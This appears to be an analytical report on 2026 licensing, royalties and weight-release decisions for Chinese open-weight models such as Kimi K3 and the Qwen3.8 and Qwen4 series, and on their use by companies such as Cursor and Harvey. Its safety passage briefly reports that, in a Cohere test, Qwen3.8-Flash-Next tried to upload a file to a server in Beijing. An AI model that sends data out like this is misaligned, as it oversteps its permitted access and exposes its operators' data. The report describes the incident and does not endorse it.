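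For K3, Moonshot dropped the name "modified MIT", as Willison noted, and added a rule for companies that offer "Model as a Service". The licence text, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, defines this as giving others access to the model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. Such a company needs a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. All the group's revenue counts, so a large cloud company exceeds the threshold before it earns anything from K3. Interconnected calls the figure "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

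A car maker of any size can run K3 for its own staff without paying, and a software company can build it into a finished product if customers use it only through that product's features. Services that only pass requests on to other hosts are also exempt. The rule is therefore much narrower than the one described in ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026), which reports that businesses and other large-scale users need a commercial licence.

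Alibaba set a higher threshold for Qwen3.8-Max but applied it to more kinds of business. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) gives the limit as $50 million in revenue over twelve months, for companies that host the model or sell an "AI Work Assistant". Alibaba's licence for another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has no revenue threshold. A user pasted the licence text on the model's Hugging Face page, where others asked why Qwen had not used Apache 2.0. The text defines a work assistant as an independent product mainly for coding or office work, and gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Even a two-person start-up would therefore need Alibaba's permission to build a coding assistant on Flash-Next. It would not need permission for a translation tool, or for an assistant that is one feature of a product with another main purpose.

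MiniMax's licence for M3 also has a $20 million threshold, but it applies to the annual revenue of the product that uses the model, according to 钛媒体's *免费的代价* (2026). Commercial users below the threshold must still label their product "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify the company once. M3's terms are therefore stricter than K3's for a small business, but looser for a large company with a product that earns little.

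| Model | Licence | Who must show the model's name | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Nobody | Nobody |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Hy4 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Kimi K2.5 | Modified MIT | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | As for K2.5, with exemptions | Hosts with over $20 million in group revenue in 12 months |
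| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | Commercial products, even small ones | Products with over $20 million in annual revenue |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | As for K2.5 | Hosts and work assistants with over $50 million in revenue in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen Community License | As for K2.5 | Hosts and work assistants of any size |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Qwen Research License | – | All commercial users |

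The display rule for Qwen3.8-Max comes from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, which likens the licence to MIT with a duty of attribution.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

A large business can easily overlook even a licence condition that requires no payment. In March 2026, the American company Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. The launch blog post described Cursor's own training work at length but did not mention Kimi.

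Within a day, a developer found the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515" in the service's API logs. 王 interprets it as Kimi K2.5, reinforcement learning and a training date of 17 March. Moonshot employees then pointed out that Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, was identical to theirs. Labs usually build their own tokenizers, so an exact match is strong evidence of a shared origin. The employees also said that nobody had asked them for permission.

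Cursor was earning about $167 million a month at the time, more than eight times the revenue threshold, but its interface showed only the name Composer 2. Cursor confirmed that the model was built on Kimi. Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. The duty to show Kimi's name still applies, because the licence also covers models derived from Kimi. A Cursor founder called the omission a mistake.

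The dispute ended on 20 March, when Moonshot's official account publicly congratulated Cursor. It wrote that Moonshot was proud to provide Composer 2's foundation, and that Cursor used K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot did not mention the missing label or any payment in the statement, which Willison reproduces. The statement is hard to reconcile with what the employees had said, unless Cursor's permission came through Fireworks and the employees did not know about it. Two months later, Cursor named the base model in the first sentence of its announcement of Composer 2.5.

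Moonshot learned of the missing label because Cursor had left a revealing name in its software. A more careful company might have hidden the model's origin for longer, though the tokenizer could still have exposed it. The same problem can arise even with permissive licences. The Japanese company Rakuten released a model that same week, and within twelve hours users found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek-V3 and left out the original licence file. Rakuten added the file after they complained.

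Moonshot's newer licence would require little more of a company like Cursor. A coding tool probably counts as a finished product, so its maker would not need a separate agreement for K3. If the maker used K3 through one of Moonshot's certified hosts, it would not have to show the name either. Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max would require Cursor to negotiate, because a coding tool is a work assistant under its terms.

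### How a lab would count a host's sales

Moonshot can easily find out who hosts K3, since a host has to advertise the model to sell it, but finding out how much a host has sold is much harder. The K3 licence sets no royalty rate and does not require a host to report its sales or open its records, so Moonshot has to settle these terms in the separate agreement.

Those agreements are proving hard to write. Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* lists three unresolved issues in the August talks: how to split the revenue, who may see which data, and how to audit token counts. The $20 million threshold obliges a host to negotiate, but not to pay the 30% that Moonshot wants.

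A small host that charges by the token can calculate its K3 revenue fairly easily. Large cloud companies, 钛媒体 explains, instead sell big customers annual contracts that combine many services, with discounts and reserved capacity. Suppose a customer signs a $30 million contract at 20% below list price and uses K3 worth $1 million at list price. A 30% royalty would be $300,000 on the list price or $240,000 on the discounted price. If the cloud company includes K3 for free to win the contract, it could argue that it owes nothing. Moonshot would need records to check any of these figures, and the cloud company may have promised its customers that it would keep those records private.

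### Goldman Sachs's case for "paid weights"

In July, Goldman Sachs described "paid weights", which would let labs earn money from other companies' use of a model without closing it (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). According to Økonomisk Ugebrev, Goldman expects more labs to move to community licences, which set terms for commercial use, and forecasts that the use of Chinese models, measured in tokens, will grow 25-fold by 2030.

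Goldman's price estimates show why labs would want the fees and why hosts might resist them. 华尔街见闻's *高盛深度报告* (2026) reports that the best Chinese models cost about $1 per million tokens, compared with $4 to $8 for the best American ones. Goldman estimates that the gross margin on running these Chinese models is 10% to 20%. A 30% royalty on that $1 would be 30 cents, but a host with those margins has 10 to 20 cents left after its computing costs.

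### What a royalty would bring in

The table shows what a lab would receive if one host sold $10 million of access to the lab's model in a year. The last column shows how much all hosts together would have to sell for the lab to recover $200 million, which is what Kotasthane and colleagues estimate a frontier open-weight model costs.

| Royalty rate | Lab's income from $10 million of sales | Hosts' sales needed to earn $200 million |
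|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $2 billion |
| 20% | $2 million | $1 billion |
| 30% | $3 million | $667 million |

钛媒体 reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $300 million in mid-June. Hosts would need more than twice that amount in annual K3 sales for royalties alone to cover such a cost, even at the highest rate Moonshot has asked for.

A royalty can bring in more than a lab keeps from its own sales. Z.ai's gross margin on API access was 24.6% in the first half of 2026, according to Lee (2026) in the South China Morning Post, a newspaper that Alibaba owns. At that margin, Z.ai would make a gross profit of $2.46 million on $10 million of sales. A 30% royalty on the same sales by another host would bring in $3 million, and Z.ai would not have to obtain the chips to run the model.

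A host with a 20% margin spends $8 million on computing to make those $10 million of sales, so it would lose $1 million after paying the royalty. To break even, it would have to raise prices by 14%, or by 29% if its margin were only 10%, assuming it lost no customers. K3 costs well over $1 per million tokens, so its hosts may have more room to pay the royalty. But a royalty near 30% probably works only for a model that customers would still choose at a higher price.

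DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models through OpenRouter, according to Epoch AI data reported by Lee. The rest goes to other companies. A 30% royalty on that remainder would raise DeepSeek's share of each dollar spent from 8 cents to almost 36, if prices and usage stayed the same. DeepSeek may already receive a larger share of spending on its models elsewhere, because OpenRouter's customers switch between hosts unusually easily.

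Some labs have begun to collect royalties. Reuters reports that Moonshot has signed deals with several smaller cloud platforms and that the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International announced one in July. It adds that Alibaba is seeking similar deals for its own model. Amazon began offering Moonshot's K3 in September and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in early October. A Chinese news outlet reported that Z.ai gets a share of Amazon's revenue from GLM-5.3. These deals don't yet show that royalties can support a lab. Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* finds that commercial licensing is not a mainstream source of revenue for Chinese open-source models.

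### Enforcement across borders

A lab in Beijing would probably have to sue a host in the host's own country. The K3 licence does not specify which country's law applies, and a host might argue that copyright does not protect a file of numbers produced by automated training. More practically, Moonshot can put pressure on hosts by deciding which ones to certify, and it could give paying hosts earlier access to its next model. Neither matters much to a host that does not plan to offer that model.

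American policy is a greater risk to Moonshot's royalties. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklisting. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports both statements and Moonshot's denial. Financial sanctions could make it illegal for American cloud companies to pay Moonshot, even if K3 were already running on their servers.

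### Labs that charge nothing

A host that finds Moonshot's terms too expensive can instead offer a competing model that is free to host. DeepSeek takes no share of other hosts' revenue, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence in August, a month after K3 came out. The more closely such models match K3, the less Moonshot can charge.

钛媒体 argues that Z.ai can afford a free licence because 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from its own platform and API. On this view, the licence is cheap advertising, because developers try the model wherever they find it, get used to it and eventually become Z.ai's customers. But according to Epoch AI, 12 companies offered GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter the day after Z.ai published the weights, and 20 days later 26 did, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai. Total use rose by 17%, while Z.ai's own daily volume fell by 70%. Some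 of those developers may still move to Z.ai later, but in those three weeks the free licence mainly helped its competitors.

A new Z.ai licence requires cloud companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before they use its model, but it does not charge them, 王 reports. If Amazon is sharing revenue from GLM-5.3 with Z.ai, then Z.ai is earning royalties that its licence does not require.

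Labs that charge can argue that they are still publishing their best work. Qwen3.8-Max was the first model in Alibaba's Max tier to get an open release, according to its model card. If Alibaba would otherwise have withheld the weights, even a start-up that has to negotiate for a licence is better off. DeepSeek releases its flagships for free, so a lab does not always need to charge in order to publish, but DeepSeek's unusually low running costs make its example difficult for other labs to follow.

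noze suggests that outsiders can plan around a promise of open weights only once the lab has given a date, a licence and a model card. By that standard, they can't yet plan around MiniMax's promise to publish M4.

### Are these models still open?

K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are open-weight but not open source, because their licences restrict commercial use and standard open-source licences do not. Hugging Face lists K3's licence as "other". The difference hardly matters to a researcher or a company running the model on its own servers, but it matters a great deal to a growing host. A host can start selling access to K3 without paying a licence fee, but must negotiate once its revenue passes $20 million, when it may already have customers who depend on the model. Since the licence sets no price, the host cannot know in advance how much it will have to pay to keep selling K3.

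## Alibaba's open flagship in August 2026 and closed one in November

Among its top-tier models, Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026, published those of Qwen3.8-Max in August and withheld those of Qwen4-Max in November.

### Qwen3.7-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May at $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, according to the business blog Digital Applied (2026). The model scored 56.6 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and ranked fifth in the world and first among Chinese models at the time.

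Alibaba promoted the model as an agent that could work alone for long periods. In the company's own test, Qwen3.7-Max spent 35 hours speeding up a small but heavily used part of a language model's software, on a chip that was not in its training. It called its tools 1,158 times, and the finished code ran about ten times as fast as a standard version, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

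Digital Applied reported that Alibaba planned to release the weights of a Plus version of Qwen3.7, but none had appeared by 25 May, and Alibaba seems never to have released any. Qwen's GitHub log of open models shows a 16-week gap in Alibaba's main open series, between Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April and Qwen3.8 on 12 August. During that time, Z.ai and Moonshot took turns leading among open models.

### Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3

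In mid-July, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

Alibaba put Qwen3.8-Max on sale on Monday 3 August and planned to release the weights the following week, according to Quartz (2026) and eWeek's *Alibaba Launches 2.4 Trillion-Parameter Qwen3.8-Max for Autonomous AI Tasks*. (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the launch to 2 August, which was still the date in America on Monday morning in Beijing.) Alibaba published the weights on schedule on 12 August, under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and released those of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B two days later. It was therefore the only seller of its flagship for nine days, compared with about eleven for Moonshot and K3.

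The downloadable version, which also lacks image input and tools, handles 262,144 tokens of context unless the user extends it, while the hosted one handles a million by default. Each expert layer routes each token to 10 of 512 experts, plus one that is always used, so only about 4% of the model's parameters are active at a time.

Qwen's model card compares Qwen3.8-Max with three American models on 31 tests. The Qwen model leads outright on six and ties for first on one, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads on 14. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6, up from 21.6 for Qwen3.7-Max.

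Independent results were also good. Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.8-Max 58 points on a revised version of its Intelligence Index, compared with 60 for Kimi K3 and 47 for Qwen3.7-Max. However, Qwen3.8-Max used so many tokens that it cost an average of $1.13 per task, more than K3's $0.86, even though K3's output tokens were two and a half times as expensive.

By 22 September, Alibaba had a new version of the model that scored 45, up from 40, on what must have been another, harder revision of the index, according to IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026). Alibaba said Qwen3.8-Max had done much of this work itself, designing experiments, building training data and completing 33 rounds of improvement over more than a month without human involvement. Unless Alibaba has replaced the files it published in August, people who download the model get the older version.

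### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and put it on general sale on the 16th, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Customers can use it through the API or in Alibaba's products, including the Qoder coding tool and QwenWork. Alibaba promised to open smaller Qwen4 models, but a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), notes that the launch post does not mention releasing Max's weights.

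| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| General launch | 3 August | 16 November |
| Weights | Published 12 August | Withheld |
| Parameters, total / active | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | 2.4 trillion / 71 billion, plus 328 billion in lookup tables |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $2.00 / $6.00 | $1.50 / $4.50 |
| Average cost of a Work360 task | $4.43 | $1.67 |
| Tests it leads outright in Alibaba's comparison | 6 of 31 | 4 of 16 |

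The lookup tables are one of the main changes in the new design. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* that they hold N-gram parameters, which store information about short, common sequences of text so that the model doesn't have to work it out each time. Lookups take memory but very little computation. The model also skips parts of a long text that it doesn't need for the answer.

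Work360 is Alibaba's own test of office work. Qwen4-Max needs 24% to 35% fewer tokens per task than its predecessor, and ordinary input and output tokens cost 25% less. Even with 35% fewer tokens, those two changes would reduce the cost of a task only from $4.43 to $2.16. Most of the further drop to $1.67 probably comes from cached input, which agents use heavily and which Alibaba made 70% cheaper. In China the cost fell slightly less, by 58%, from 26.58 to 11.16 yuan.

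Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding. The detailed results in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) are more mixed. Qwen4-Max narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, by 75.7 to 74.2, but scored only 48.5 on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Opus 5.5 scored 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Alibaba was therefore withholding the weights of a model that did much worse on this test than one whose weights Moonshot had already published.

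### The smaller Qwen4 models

On 4 December, eighteen days after the launch, Alibaba began to keep its promise of smaller open models by releasing Qwen4-35B-A3B. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) identifies it as the first open model in the Qwen4 series. It accepts images, has a million-token context window and is licensed under Apache 2.0. Many developers had hoped for a Qwen4-27B to replace the popular Qwen3.8-27B.

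Artificial Analysis gave it 25 points on the current version of its index, the highest score for any model under 150 billion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B scored 20, down from 52 in August because the index has become harder. In Alibaba's results, the newer model also beat Qwen3.8-27B on 10 of 12 tests, although it uses only 3 billion parameters per token and Qwen3.8-27B uses 27 billion.

The model has 57 billion parameters in total, according to Qwen's Hugging Face page, which is 22 billion more than its name suggests. The extra parameters are presumably lookup tables like those in Qwen4-Max. 智东西 reports that the model can run in 18 gigabytes of memory, which is about what the other 35 billion parameters take up at four bits each. The tables would then have to be stored somewhere slower, such as on a disk.

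People who download Alibaba's models are better off than they were in April. The largest open model in Alibaba's newest series could not replace the February flagship then, and Qwen4-35B-A3B cannot replace Qwen3.8-Max now. But they can fall back on Qwen3.8-Max, which is only three months older than Alibaba's best model, has as many parameters excluding the lookup tables, and is available from several hosts.

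### Earlier flagships were mostly closed

Before Qwen4-Max, Alibaba had released only one Max model with open weights, Qwen3.8-Max. Some coverage nevertheless treated Qwen4-Max as a break with a tradition of open flagships. The summary of Stan's article, for example, contrasts Qwen4-Max's closed weights with "earlier Qwen flagships".

Alibaba normally kept its Max models closed, so closing Qwen4-Max followed its usual practice. The open release in August was the exception, and any explanation of the November closure has to account for it as well. Some people may believe that all the earlier flagships were open because they remember February's open flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

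### Why Alibaba opened one flagship and closed the next

Neither the model card for Qwen3.8-Max nor the launch post for Qwen4-Max explains why Alibaba released or withheld the weights. The card mentions the "widespread community adoption" of earlier open Qwen models, which is a reason to release open models in general but doesn't explain why Alibaba started including Max. The evidence for each explanation is therefore indirect.

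| Explanation | Fits the open release in August? | Fits the closed one in November? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for revenue | Yes, if large hosts pay | Yes | Sales targets, licence terms, talks with hosts |
| Shortage of computing capacity | Yes | Yes, if the shortage eased | Customers waiting in May, lower running costs in November |
| Rivalry with Moonshot | Yes | No | Timing |
| A new architecture to hide | Yes | No | Alibaba had already published the architecture |
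| Safety concerns | Only if they arose later | Possibly | Changes to training, not linked to the weights |
| Chinese export rules | No, the draft came later | Weakly | The text of the draft |

**Revenue.** Chief executive Eddie Wu's sales targets are direct evidence that Alibaba wanted to earn money from its models, but not that this goal determined whether it published either flagship. In August Alibaba was seeking deals with large hosts and could hope to collect fees from them. In November it kept all the sales for itself. A wish for revenue fits both choices, so something else must have changed. Perhaps the talks with hosts went badly, or hosts took more of Alibaba's business than it had expected, but neither is documented.

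Alibaba charged less for Qwen4-Max than for Qwen3.8-Max, even though it was the only seller of the newer model. The customer in the earlier example, with 1 billion input and 200 million output tokens a month, would pay $3,200 for Qwen3.8-Max and $2,400 for Qwen4-Max. If Qwen4-Max did the same work with 24% to 35% fewer tokens, the bill would fall to about $1,560 to $1,820, roughly half the Qwen3.8-Max bill. Alibaba would then need to sell much more work to earn as much as before.

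A low price makes more sense as a way to win customers from other hosts. They were selling the open Qwen3.8-Max at Alibaba's price, and Alibaba now offers a better model for a quarter less. If it had published Qwen4-Max, those hosts could have offered the same model and perhaps matched the price. Alibaba also said in September that later versions, such as Qwen4.5 and Qwen5, would be much larger, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Training them will be expensive even if the new architecture reduces training costs as much as Alibaba says.

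**Computing capacity.** Alibaba had been unable to meet demand in May, and publishing Qwen3.8-Max let other companies serve some of the waiting customers. Qwen4-Max uses a quarter fewer active parameters per token and up to 35% fewer tokens per task. If computation falls in proportion, the same chips can do up to about twice as many tasks, and Alibaba needs outside hosts less. This would explain why it opened the more demanding model and closed the more efficient one. But the estimate is based only on the two designs, and demand may have grown faster than efficiency. Alibaba also kept Qwen3.7-Max closed in May, when customers were already waiting.

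**Rivalry with Moonshot.** The August timing strongly suggests that K3 influenced the release. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents it as Alibaba's answer to Moonshot. K3 cannot have prompted Alibaba to build the model, because a model that size takes far longer than a few days to train. But deciding to publish one takes much less time, and Alibaba had just watched two smaller companies lead the field it had been best known for.

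If Alibaba's policy were to match Moonshot's open releases, though, it should also have published the weights of Qwen4-Max. Those of Kimi K3.1 Pro were on Hugging Face by 5 November, eleven days before Qwen4-Max came out. Alibaba may have felt that it had restored its reputation in August and didn't need to again. If so, rivalry could explain the open release in August, and Alibaba's usual practice of keeping its flagships closed would be enough to explain November.

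Qwen4-Max was the first flagship with a new architecture, and Alibaba might have kept the model closed to hide that design from competitors. Qwen3.8-Max used the architecture of Qwen3.5, which had been public since February, so releasing it revealed little about Alibaba's methods.

But Alibaba had already published the design. On 26 August it released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight preview of the Qwen4 architecture (Constantin, 2026, *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*). That model has the same kind of lookup tables, which hold 51 billion parameters, and similar changes to how the network passes information between layers and reads long texts. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that Alibaba released it early so that developers could prepare for the full Qwen4 family. Anyone can also inspect Qwen4-35B-A3B. Alibaba may still be protecting its training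 data or what it learned about training the design at full size.

**Safety.** Alibaba said it had removed training data that would make Qwen4-Max better at cyberattacks, while keeping data about finding and fixing flaws. It also trained the model to reduce the risk of people using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Stan relates these changes to scrutiny of earlier models, including an October test in which the Canadian company Cohere said Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing.

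The scrutiny came between the two flagships, so it could help explain why Alibaba became more cautious, but Alibaba did not say it was withholding the weights for safety. Moonshot also removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro and then published the model. Such changes matter most for a model that others will download, so if anything they would make it easier for Alibaba to release Qwen4-Max later.

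**Chinese export rules.** On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes how the draft would treat different ways of reaching foreign users:

- Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas.
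- Foreign customers could still use a model through a website, app or API without a licence.
- Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

The exemption for technology that is already public gives companies a reason to open their models, so it cannot explain why Alibaba closed one. Alibaba runs some models in data centres in Singapore and Virginia. If Qwen4-Max counted as restricted, Alibaba might need permission to install it there, but it would not need that permission if the model were already public.

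The treatment of API access, however, favours closed models. A company that runs a model in China and sells access abroad would need no licence, while one that publishes a restricted model would still have to apply, even if the procedure is simple. Until the final list takes effect, companies must also register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This requirement might have persuaded Alibaba to wait.

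But the draft has not stopped other large releases. Tencent published the weights of Hy4 on 20 November, four days after Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights.

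## Effects on those who build on open models

Alibaba's decision to withhold some of its flagships has so far had little measurable effect on people who build on open models. Developers kept adapting Qwen at a steady rate after April 2026, and Moonshot and Z.ai published models about as good as those Alibaba kept closed. People already committed to Qwen lost the most. Some had to wait months for a new model in the size they used, or start again with another lab's model.

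### Downloads and derivatives since April

Before April, Qwen had about half of all downloads of Chinese and American open language models. By March, Lambert and Brand had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, including 942 million of Qwen, and 723 million of American ones. In October, The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) also put Qwen at half of language-model downloads, with Meta down from 30% to 5%. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run news site and may count downloads differently, so this is only rough evidence that Qwen kept its share.

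Qwen stayed far ahead in downloads on Hugging Face. The site's summer review counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion is harder to interpret because Fortune reported it as six months of downloads, while China Daily calls it a cumulative total across all platforms.

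Derivative models are a better sign of whether developers lost interest, because someone has to choose Qwen and modify it. Constellation Research quotes the summer review's finding that developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day from January through July 2026, so any drop after April was small. The total rose from 151,448 in the summer to more than 170,000 by 30 November, when Hugging Face published its fall review, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). That is at least 150 a day since the end of July. Because 170,000 is a rounded minimum, growth may have slowed a little or not at all.

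Most of this activity involves models far smaller than the ones Alibaba withheld. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Many of the smallest are not chatbots. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning. People and programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that no model from 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. Download totals would hardly change if every lab closed its largest models.

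Large models matter more on services that pass requests on to hosted models. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled almost a third of AI requests in June on Vercel, a platform for running web applications. The six most popular models on OpenRouter then all came from Chinese developers. 龙 names Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu but not Alibaba, which had published no new large model since February. Developers who rented large open models had plenty of alternatives to Alibaba's.

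A gap in the middle sizes did more harm. Alibaba's 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, released around the end of February, had no open successor of similar size until 26 August, when the company released a 125-billion-parameter model. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026) calls it Qwen3.8-Flash, but OODA Loop specifies that the published weights are those of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a prototype of the Qwen4 design. Flash-Next's licence is also stricter than the older model's Apache 2.0 licence.

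Alibaba also loses the work of outsiders when it withholds weights, because they can't convert a model without downloading it. Outsiders made all but 54 of the 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, The AI Wire reports.

### How far the best open models trail the closed ones

Between January and May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, when the estimate was about three months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the gap sounds smaller in months than in points.

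Alibaba's closed models can't explain much of it, because they were no better than the open models other labs released in the same month.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | Closed | 159.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | Open | 151.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 20 April | Closed | 150.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | Open | 149.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 April | Closed | 149.1 |
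| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | Open | 148.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, tested as Qwen3.5-Plus | 16 February | Open | 146.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, tested as Qwen3.6-Flash | 16 April | Open | 145.2 |

If Alibaba had released Qwen3.6-Plus openly on launch day, it would have been the best open model for five days, until GLM-5.1 came out. Max-Preview would never have led, because Kimi K2.6 came out the same day and scored higher. The uncertainty ranges are about 10 to 12 points wide, so the true order could differ, but these scores don't suggest that Alibaba was holding back a model far ahead of its Chinese rivals. Builders who insisted on Qwen were worse off, because the new 35B model scored a point below the February flagship, while Plus scored 3 points above it.

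The gap now depends heavily on the kind of work. The fall review puts it at 2 to 5 months on a ranking that combines many tests, 凤凰网 reports. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks when all models used the same agent software, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the best model. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task, less than a third of Fable 5's $13.41. Open models do much worse on scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 13% and most of the open models tested scored below 10%.

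Other tests also put open models further behind than the combined ranking does. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study that found open models 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, and a September study that found them about 7 months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Open models come closest in programming, possibly because labs compete hardest for customers there.

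Z.ai and Moonshot now lead among open models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best open model in Epoch's cybersecurity study. It scored 48.6 on the Artificial Analysis index and its weights were released on 4 September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on that index, but the scores are from different months, and Artificial Analysis has revised its tests so often that a 1.6-point difference means little.

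Open models can also now do paid work that earlier ones could not. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the excitement about it in January 2025. They judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. The claim about R1 is probably overstated, since many companies built it into their products in early 2025, but the newer models can do far more of a programmer's job than R1 could.

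### Companies that build on Chinese weights

In August the legal AI company Harvey, valued at $11 billion, released a model built on Kimi K3. The columnist 王 reports that Harvey trained it for two months on 150 Nvidia B300 chips. The share of legal tasks the model completed in full rose from 10.8% to 19.7%, at the same cost per task. At the $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the training cost about $1.1 million, or about 0.5% of the $200 million estimate for training a frontier open-weight model from scratch. Moonshot published K3's weights only on 27 July, less than two months before Harvey's release, so Harvey may have had early access or may have spent part of the two months on another model.

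Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, spent $40 million on a model it announced at the end of August. Its press release mentioned only a strong open-source foundation, but the company's technology chief named Alibaba's Qwen3.5 when an interviewer asked. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London spent months recalibrating Qwen3.5 before building on it, and they called the recalibrated version Snowdon. The technology chief compared using someone else's model to renting a house and training one's own to buying one.

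Thomson Reuters can keep using Qwen3.5 whatever Alibaba does with later flagships, but it might have to negotiate with Alibaba to build on a newer model. Its revenue is far above the $50 million threshold in the Qwen3.8-Max licence, so it would need an agreement if its product counted as a work assistant.

Other companies use the weights without such a large project. Red Hat notes that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said the company uses Qwen in production because it is faster and cheaper than OpenAI's models. Siemens has built Alibaba's models into its industrial software, according to 王.

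Cost is one reason for these choices. 龙 cites a June UBS report that found about 60% of companies were restricting their AI spending in some way. Many send easy tasks to cheap models and save the expensive ones for difficult reasoning and important code. Companies also want control. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says technology companies don't want their core abilities to depend on a closed API they can't control. Harvey has a particular reason to worry because OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving into legal work, and OpenAI, one of its investors, could become its competitor.

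### The 18-day withdrawal in June

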